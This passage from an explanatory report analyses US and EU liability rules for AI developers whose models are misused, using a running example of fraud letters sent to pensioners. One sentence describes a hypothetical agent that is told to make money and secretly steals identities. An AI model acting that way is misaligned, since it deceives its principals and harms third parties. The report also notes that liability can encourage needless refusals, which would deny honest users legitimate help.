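Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer that couldn't buy enough insurance, or prove that it could pay for the harm itself, would not be allowed to release its model. Insurers would want evidence of safety because their own money would be at risk. Developers would also start paying for the risk at release, instead of years later in court.

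Insurance could correct the weakness of strict liability in Ramakrishnan's example. If an insurer knew which safety regime the developer used, a fair price for $200 billion of cover would be $1 billion under the $50 million regime and $200 million under the $200 million regime. Even a developer with $5 billion in assets would then choose the safer regime. It would make the same choice with less cover, as long as its cover and assets together exceeded $37.5 billion.

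This depends on whether insurers can tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. They struggled to do this for bars, and they have even less experience to draw on for disasters that have never happened. If they charged every developer the same premium, a developer couldn't lower its premium by spending more on safety.

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required nuclear companies to buy insurance up to a limit and protected them from liability above it. Weil says that van der Merwe and colleagues suggested this as a possible model for AI, but he rejects it because developers would no longer have to worry about the cost of the worst disasters. He thinks the arrangement makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes.

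### Why a company might prefer not to know

A company that tests its model for dangerous abilities may create evidence against itself. The results can help victims prove that the model caused their injuries, and can show that the company knew about the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan accepts that a company can present its tests as proof of care, but he expects the fear of lawsuits to discourage some companies from investigating risks or publishing what they find. Lawsuits over toxic chemicals raise the same problem, but he considers it more serious for AI because so much of the expertise belongs to the companies.

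The incentive is strongest when a company is liable only for harm it knew about. Suppose that swindlers use an assistant to commit 100 frauds of $10,000 each in a year. Monitoring accounts would cost the provider $300,000 and would flag every fraud. Staff would stop 80 of them, but the other 20 would happen too quickly. If every victim could trace the fraud to the assistant, the provider's costs would be:

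| Rule | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Negligence, if reasonable care requires monitoring | $1 million | $300,000 |
| Liability for every fraud the provider knew about and failed to stop | $0 | $500,000 |

Monitoring costs $300,000 and prevents $800,000 of harm, so it is worthwhile. A provider liable only for frauds it knew about would still avoid it. Extending liability to frauds the provider should have known about would correct this, but a court would then have to decide what monitoring was reasonable, as it does under negligence.

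Strict liability and negligence give the right result here only because the victims can trace their losses. If just one in ten could, monitoring would cost the provider more than it saved under either rule, as with the extra safety training described earlier.

Ramakrishnan worries that developers may choose products that are harder to trace. Victims of an attack may never be able to prove that the attacker used a particular downloaded model, so strict liability could make it more attractive to publish a dangerous model for anyone to download. A negligence rule creates the same incentive, but a jury could also decide that publishing the model was careless.

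Lawsuits about fault can also reveal information. The Tumbler Ridge claimants have publicised what they say OpenAI's safety staff recommended, because it supports their accusation of carelessness. Under strict liability they would have had less reason to look for this information, though they might still have wanted it for a punitive damages claim.

### Proposed remedies

Ramakrishnan suggests several ways for legislatures to penalize developers for remaining ignorant of risks. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm, disclose it, or hire independent experts to investigate such risks. After a catastrophe, directors and senior managers could be personally liable for failing to hire those experts. The same penalties could apply if the company had left out a safety measure that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the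 catastrophe.

Personal liability could also help with bankruptcy, because managers would have their own money at stake even after the company's ran out. But they would probably want insurance against it, and a manager's fortune is tiny compared with $200 billion. The weakness of a rule about competitors' safety measures is that a developer might try to persuade its rivals not to introduce expensive ones.

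Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would be enough. He concludes that governments should require the leading developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and should give officials or independent experts the power to check that they do so before anyone is hurt. Weil also supports basic testing and rules that make companies preserve information. In the interview he favoured a regulator that would mainly decide how much insurance each developer needs, and could block a model if insurance and damages were not enough. But Weil would still rely mainly on liability and use regulation to fill the gaps, while Ramakrishnan thinks liability can't be the main protection against the most dangerous systems.

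### What would the pensioners have to prove?

For the pensioner letters, the choice of rule changes both what the victims have to prove and what the provider has to do.

| Rule | When the provider would owe damages | What care it would have to take |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for all misuse | The assistant wrote the letters and they caused the loss | None in particular, though it would save money by taking any precaution that costs less than the damages it avoids |
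| Negligence | A reasonable precaution would have stopped the letters | Usual fraud filters, attention to suspicious accounts, and checks on bulk senders if these cost less than the harm they prevent |
| Liability based on knowledge | It had a clear warning about the swindler and failed to act | A prompt response to complaints and to any statement that the bond is invented |

Under negligence, the pensioners would also have to prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. Weil sees this as a serious obstacle, because it is hard to show how a model would have behaved after another test or with another filter. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In a 1998 case, a federal appeals court said that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court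 may infer that the act caused it. This would help the pensioners if the provider had left out a filter, though the provider could still argue that the user could have done the same harm with a downloaded model.

The pensioners face another obstacle under negligence because their loss was purely financial. American courts recognise a duty to avoid causing such loss only in narrow circumstances, so a careless provider could owe them nothing.

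Ramakrishnan wants courts to close part of this gap by requiring developers to take care that their models don't do things that would be serious crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. If the swindler told the assistant that the bond was invented and it wrote the letters anyway, the pensioners might have a claim, because a person who did the same would be helping with a fraud. If he said nothing, the duty probably wouldn't help them, because an unsuspecting typist would have committed no crime.

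## Which laws would create, limit or remove this liability?

Courts may take years to decide what a provider owes the victims of its users, but a legislature could settle the question with one statute. American politicians have proposed removing this liability outright, lifting it in exchange for safety checks, and extending it. By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these proposals. The European Union has rewritten its product liability rules to cover AI, but the new rules exclude purely financial losses like the pensioners'. Most of these laws and proposals apply to "developers", the companies that build AI models, which are usually also the providers.

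### The White House's plan to protect developers

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (20 March 2026) recommends that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". One recommendation would bar states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. The pensioners' state could still prosecute the swindler but might not be able to make the provider pay for what he did.

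The effect is uncertain because the framework would also preserve state laws of general applicability, including laws against fraud. Negligence law applies to everyone, so Congress would have to decide which recommendation takes priority when a victim sues a provider for negligence over a user's crime. The meaning of "penalize" is also unclear, since a fine is a penalty but compensation for a victim usually isn't. The framework lists no exceptions, whereas the federal law that shields the gun industry has one for companies that knowingly break sales laws.

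Supporters of immunity make two main arguments. The first is uniformity, since the White House wants one national standard instead of "fifty discordant ones". That supports having a federal rule, but a federal negligence rule would be just as uniform as immunity. The second is that liability would be unfair. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, accepts that companies are generally not liable for what other people do with products they sell lawfully.

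*The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (Lyons, 2025) argues that general legal principles are enough, and that special penalties for using AI will discourage adoption and favour large companies over start-ups. This is a good argument against harsher rules for AI alone, but it also counts against giving AI developers an immunity that other manufacturers don't have.

Critics object that the law has long held manufacturers responsible for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* also accuses AI companies of telling legislators that existing law already covers AI, then telling judges that chatbots are not products and that the companies owe no duty of care. If Congress preserved only general laws, states could not easily fix any gaps that such arguments exposed.

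When Congress has overridden state laws, it has usually replaced them with a federal rule, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The framework offers little to replace state liability for misuse. It asks Congress to strengthen law enforcement against AI-enabled scams aimed at older people. This might catch more scammers, but it would give providers no new reason to refuse to help them.

### Who produced the harmful letter?

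The recommendation assumes that a court can separate a developer's product from a third party's conduct. Tran points out that this is hard with generative AI, because the model's design and the user's instructions produce the output together. The swindler supplied the pensioners' names and invented the bond, but the assistant wrote most of the words and made the tone warm. The provider decided how to train the assistant and which requests to filter.

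Suppose a state considers three laws:

- Providers must test whether their assistants will write fraudulent investment offers.
- Providers must watch accounts for signs of fraud and close suspicious ones.
- Providers must pay a fine for every fraudulent letter their assistants write.

The testing law regulates design, and the fine punishes the provider for what its users do. The monitoring law is harder to classify because it regulates how the provider runs its service, but the provider would usually be penalized only after a user had committed fraud.

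Tran expects states to avoid this uncertainty by writing narrow laws. As an example of a safe law, she gives California's requirement that operators of companion chatbots have a protocol for users in crisis. Duties to monitor users continually, or to adapt safeguards as users' behaviour changes, would be easier for developers to challenge. Losing those duties would be serious, because fraud is often easier to recognise from a whole account than from one message.

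### What has Congress done since?

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a broad AI law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes their argument that AI risks "don't stop at state lines". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

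The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which grew out of that draft, would override much less state law than the White House wanted. States could not impose new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits of how they handle those risks, or report incidents. The bill preserves general laws that don't target AI developers, so victims could still sue for negligence. A state law making AI developers strictly liable would probably survive too, since the bill's restrictions don't cover compensation.

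The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan (2026) lists no later action. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would override state AI laws and create a duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators had published no text by mid-September. The bill's effect on liability would depend largely on whether victims could sue over a breach of that duty or only the government could enforce it.

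Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Protection in exchange for a certificate

The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a compromise in 2025, in the paper on private governance that distinguished misuse from a model escaping its developer's control. Developers would give up some independence in return for protection from lawsuits over misuse. The scheme would work as follows:

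1. A government body licenses private organisations that have technical expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. Each organisation publishes safety and security standards.
3. A developer that wants protection chooses an organisation, which checks whether the developer meets its standards and repeats the check regularly.
4. While the certificate lasts, people harmed by users' misuse can't sue the developer for damages.
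5. The organisation can withdraw a certificate, and the government can withdraw the organisation's licence if it ignores violations.

Victims could still sue the user. They could also sue a certified developer that had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful, or whose model had malfunctioned. The pensioners could sue the provider if it had lied to its certifier about its fraud filters, but not if it had merely overlooked a better filter.

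Certification has an advantage over damages when few victims can identify the assistant involved. Damages then give its provider little reason to pay for extra safety training, but a certifier could require the training anyway. The certifier could also test for needless refusals, which damages tend to encourage.

But a certified provider would have little financial reason to do more than the certifier asked. If the standards didn't mention the training, the provider would save nothing in damages by paying for it, even if every victim could trace the letters. Texas bars had a similar incentive when the state gave them immunity for training their staff. Certifiers might also compete for customers by being lenient, as some auditors seem to have done. Ball answers that the government can withdraw a certifier's licence, but officials would have to notice the leniency first, and they might not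 do so until after a disaster.

The exchange also depends on how much liability developers expect to face without it. A provider that expects few lawsuits over fraud won't accept expensive checks to avoid them, but one facing 41 lawsuits over a shooting might. The White House's recommendation would therefore undermine Ball's, because Congress would protect developers from state lawsuits without conditions, leaving them little reason to earn that protection.

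### Other conditional shields

AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes a California bill, SB 813, that would have protected developers who complied with standards set by third parties, even if those standards were not part of the law. The bill shares the main weakness of Ball's scheme, which is that the value of the protection depends on the quality of the standards.

Texas has enacted a narrower protection. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with intent to encourage crime. The act doesn't make a company liable for somebody else's prohibited use of its system. A company can also defend itself by showing that it found the violation through its own testing, which gives it a reason to look for problems. But only the state's attorney general can sue under the act, and these defences don't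 apply to a victim's ordinary negligence claim.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a federal bill from 2025, would protect AI developers when a professional uses their models to serve a client, provided the developers publish certain information about those models. It could therefore protect the provider over a mistake like the guarantee that the honest adviser's assistant invented. It would not protect a provider sued over the swindler's letters, which are the kind of misuse Ball's protection is for.

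### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill by the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would let victims sue AI developers in federal court. A developer would owe damages if its product caused harm in one of four ways:

- The developer designed it carelessly.
- The developer carelessly failed to give adequate instructions or warnings.
- The product didn't do what the developer had expressly promised.
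- The product was in a defective condition that made it unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

The last ground is a form of strict liability, because the developer would owe damages even if it had taken all possible care. This ground also covers misuse directly. Providers publish reports about people who use their assistants for fraud, so they could hardly claim that fraud was unforeseeable.

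The pensioners would still have to prove that the assistant was defective. They could argue that an assistant that will write fraudulent offers is unreasonably dangerous. The provider would reply that the assistant is meant to write persuasive letters. A court would probably have to weigh the harm against the assistant's value to honest users, as it does in a negligence case. The bill therefore falls well short of strict liability for all misuse.

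To win a claim of careless design, the pensioners would also have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk, unless the actual design was manifestly unreasonable. A fraud filter that a competitor already used would be a strong candidate. Their claim would be harder to prove if every available filter also blocked thousands of honest advisers.

The bill would remove one serious obstacle for claimants because its definition of harm includes financial losses that negligence law often excludes. They also wouldn't need to have bought the product or signed a contract with the developer.

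### How the bill divides responsibility

The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, even for personal purposes, so the swindler is a deployer. Because he intentionally misused the product, the bill would make him liable as if he were a developer, though this adds little if the police can't find him.

Under the bill, a developer and a deployer who both contributed to the harm may each be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally lets a victim collect the whole loss from either defendant, which conflicts with limiting each one to a portion. If a jury held the provider responsible for 30% of a pensioner's $10,000 loss, the pensioner could collect $3,000 from the provider on one reading and $10,000 on the other. This wording may be one of the most important parts of the bill for fraud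 victims, because the swindler is unlikely to pay anything.

Under the bill, a deployer can also be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. An American company that built a letter-writing tool on a foreign open-weight model might have to pay for defects in that model. This would give deployers a reason to choose safer models, but it would have little effect on a swindler running the same model at home. A developer would not be liable for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification, which might include removing a downloaded model's safety training.

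The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* quotes the head of the American Association for Justice, who compares the lawsuits the bill would allow to those over any other product. The association represents trial lawyers, who would earn fees from such cases. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* raises concerns about fairness because the bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm occurred earlier. Developers could no longer change how they had designed those products.

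Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict. States could probably still give victims more protection. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as introduced, with no further progress.

### Other bills that would make suing easier

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released a draft bill two days before the White House published its framework. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, the bill would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. The draft shows that disagreement over liability doesn't simply follow party lines. In October a House Democrat also proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems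 Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 would make developers strictly liable when a model injures someone who wasn't using it, through an act that would be a crime or a civil wrong if a person did it. A court could presume that the model had the necessary intent. AI Frontiers notes that such a presumption would make claims much easier to win, because intent can be hard to prove even when only humans are involved. But the bill is meant for harm that the user didn't intend, as in Weil's example of an agent that is told to make money and secretly starts stealing identities. Like Weil's proposal, it reserves strict liability mainly for cases other than deliberate misuse.

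Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care, or that the user caused the harm.

### Safety laws that pay victims nothing

Three states regulate developers of the most advanced AI models without giving victims a new right to damages. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Illinois adds annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

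The fines are small for such companies. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* puts the state caps at $1 million to $3 million, whereas the June draft in the House would have allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, or $30 million for a violation that lasted 30 days. In either case the money would go to the government.

These laws could still help victims who sue for negligence, because a provider's breach can be evidence of carelessness. But the law must be meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, and California's law is aimed at disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It offers little guidance on how a careful provider would prevent a single shooting, and even less on how one would prevent letters to several hundred pensioners.

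A developer's own framework may be more useful as evidence. Suppose the framework promised that trained staff would review every flagged request about making a virus, and the company skipped the reviews to save money. A victim could use the promise to show what the company thought was necessary. American courts generally accept a company's internal rules as evidence but don't automatically treat them as the legal standard, partly because that would punish companies for setting high standards. A developer that expects victims to quote its framework in court similarly has a reason to write a vague one.

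The AI LEAD Act would make some of these rules much more important in claims about careless design. A court would have to treat a product as defective if it violated an applicable safety statute, at least for the risks the statute was meant to reduce. Complying with the statute would count in the developer's favour but would not guarantee a win. Under Ball's proposal, by contrast, meeting the standard would normally end the case.

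### Making outside inspectors the gatekeepers

The FRONTIER Act borrows Ball's idea of licensed private inspectors but doesn't offer developers the same reward. It would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, to hire an inspector. The inspector would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is close to the comparison economists use to decide when a gatekeeper should refuse.

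The bill would protect the inspectors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection might persuade experts to take on work that could otherwise bankrupt them. But the evidence on auditors suggests gatekeepers give fewer warnings when they have less to fear from lawsuits. The threat of losing their licence would have to replace that pressure. The bill requires the government to revoke an inspector's licence if a model the inspector approved proves too dangerous, unless the inspector identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

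The bill would do little about ordinary fraud. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes theft by deception, but only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight and causes harm on roughly the scale that California's law covers. In ordinary fraud, a person oversees the assistant and the losses are far smaller.

The definition excludes publicly available help with weapons and, more generally, information that people can find in much the same form outside AI models. A developer could therefore argue that the information was available in a library book, but not that a rival's chatbot would have provided it. This prevents each developer from excusing itself on the grounds that the others are equally careless.

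### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for harm caused by a defect. Member countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Free, open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt.

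Under the directive, an individual can claim for death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but not for purely financial loss. The pensioners therefore couldn't claim anything under it, even if they proved that the assistant was defective. They might be able to claim under national law instead. French law, for example, allows claims for financial loss caused by carelessness, while German law mostly doesn't.

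Suppose a criminal uses an assistant to write software that destroys someone's family photographs. The directive covers this kind of loss. If the assistant was defective, the provider's liability to the victim isn't reduced because the criminal also caused the harm. This is more generous to victims than making each defendant pay only its own share.

The harder question is whether the assistant was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking foreseeable use into account. The directive's preamble counts some misuse as foreseeable, such as misuse by children or inattentive users. A deliberate crime is very different, and European courts will have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect an assistant to refuse to help with one. The preamble also says that information, such as the contents of an e-book, is not a product, so a provider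 might argue that the directive covers its assistant but not the assistant's words.

Victims would have some help proving their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume the product was defective if the company refuses. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's carelessness had influenced what its system produced. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal probably made little difference to the pensioners, because the proposal's preamble excluded harm from a human decision when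 the AI system had only supplied information or advice. A provider could have argued that the swindler decided to post the letters himself.

### Who would pay?

| Law or proposal | Position in early December 2026 | Who pays | For what | Under which standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework | Recommendation to Congress | The user; states could not penalise the developer | A third party's unlawful conduct | No state liability for the developer, though its effect on general negligence law is unclear |
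| Ball's certificates | Academic proposal | The user, if the developer is certified | Harm from misuse | Developer pays only for recklessness, gross negligence or deceit |
| Texas AI act | In force | Companies pay the state | Prohibited AI practices, but not another person's prohibited use | Intent |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the Senate | The developer, and a user who deliberately misuses the product | Physical, financial, reputational and emotional harm | Negligence, broken promises, or strict liability for defects, including those exposed by foreseeable misuse |
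| Rhode Island bill | Not enacted | The developer | Injuries to outsiders that the user did not intend | Strict liability |
| California, New York and Illinois safety laws | California's in force, the others to follow | The developer pays the state | Breaking rules on catastrophic risk | Compliance with the statute |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee in the House | The developer pays the federal government or a state | Breaking rules on catastrophic risk | Compliance with the statute; victims keep ordinary negligence claims |
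| EU Product Liability Directive | National laws due by 9 December | The manufacturer | Injury, property damage and loss of personal data | Strict liability, once the victim proves a defect or the court presumes one |
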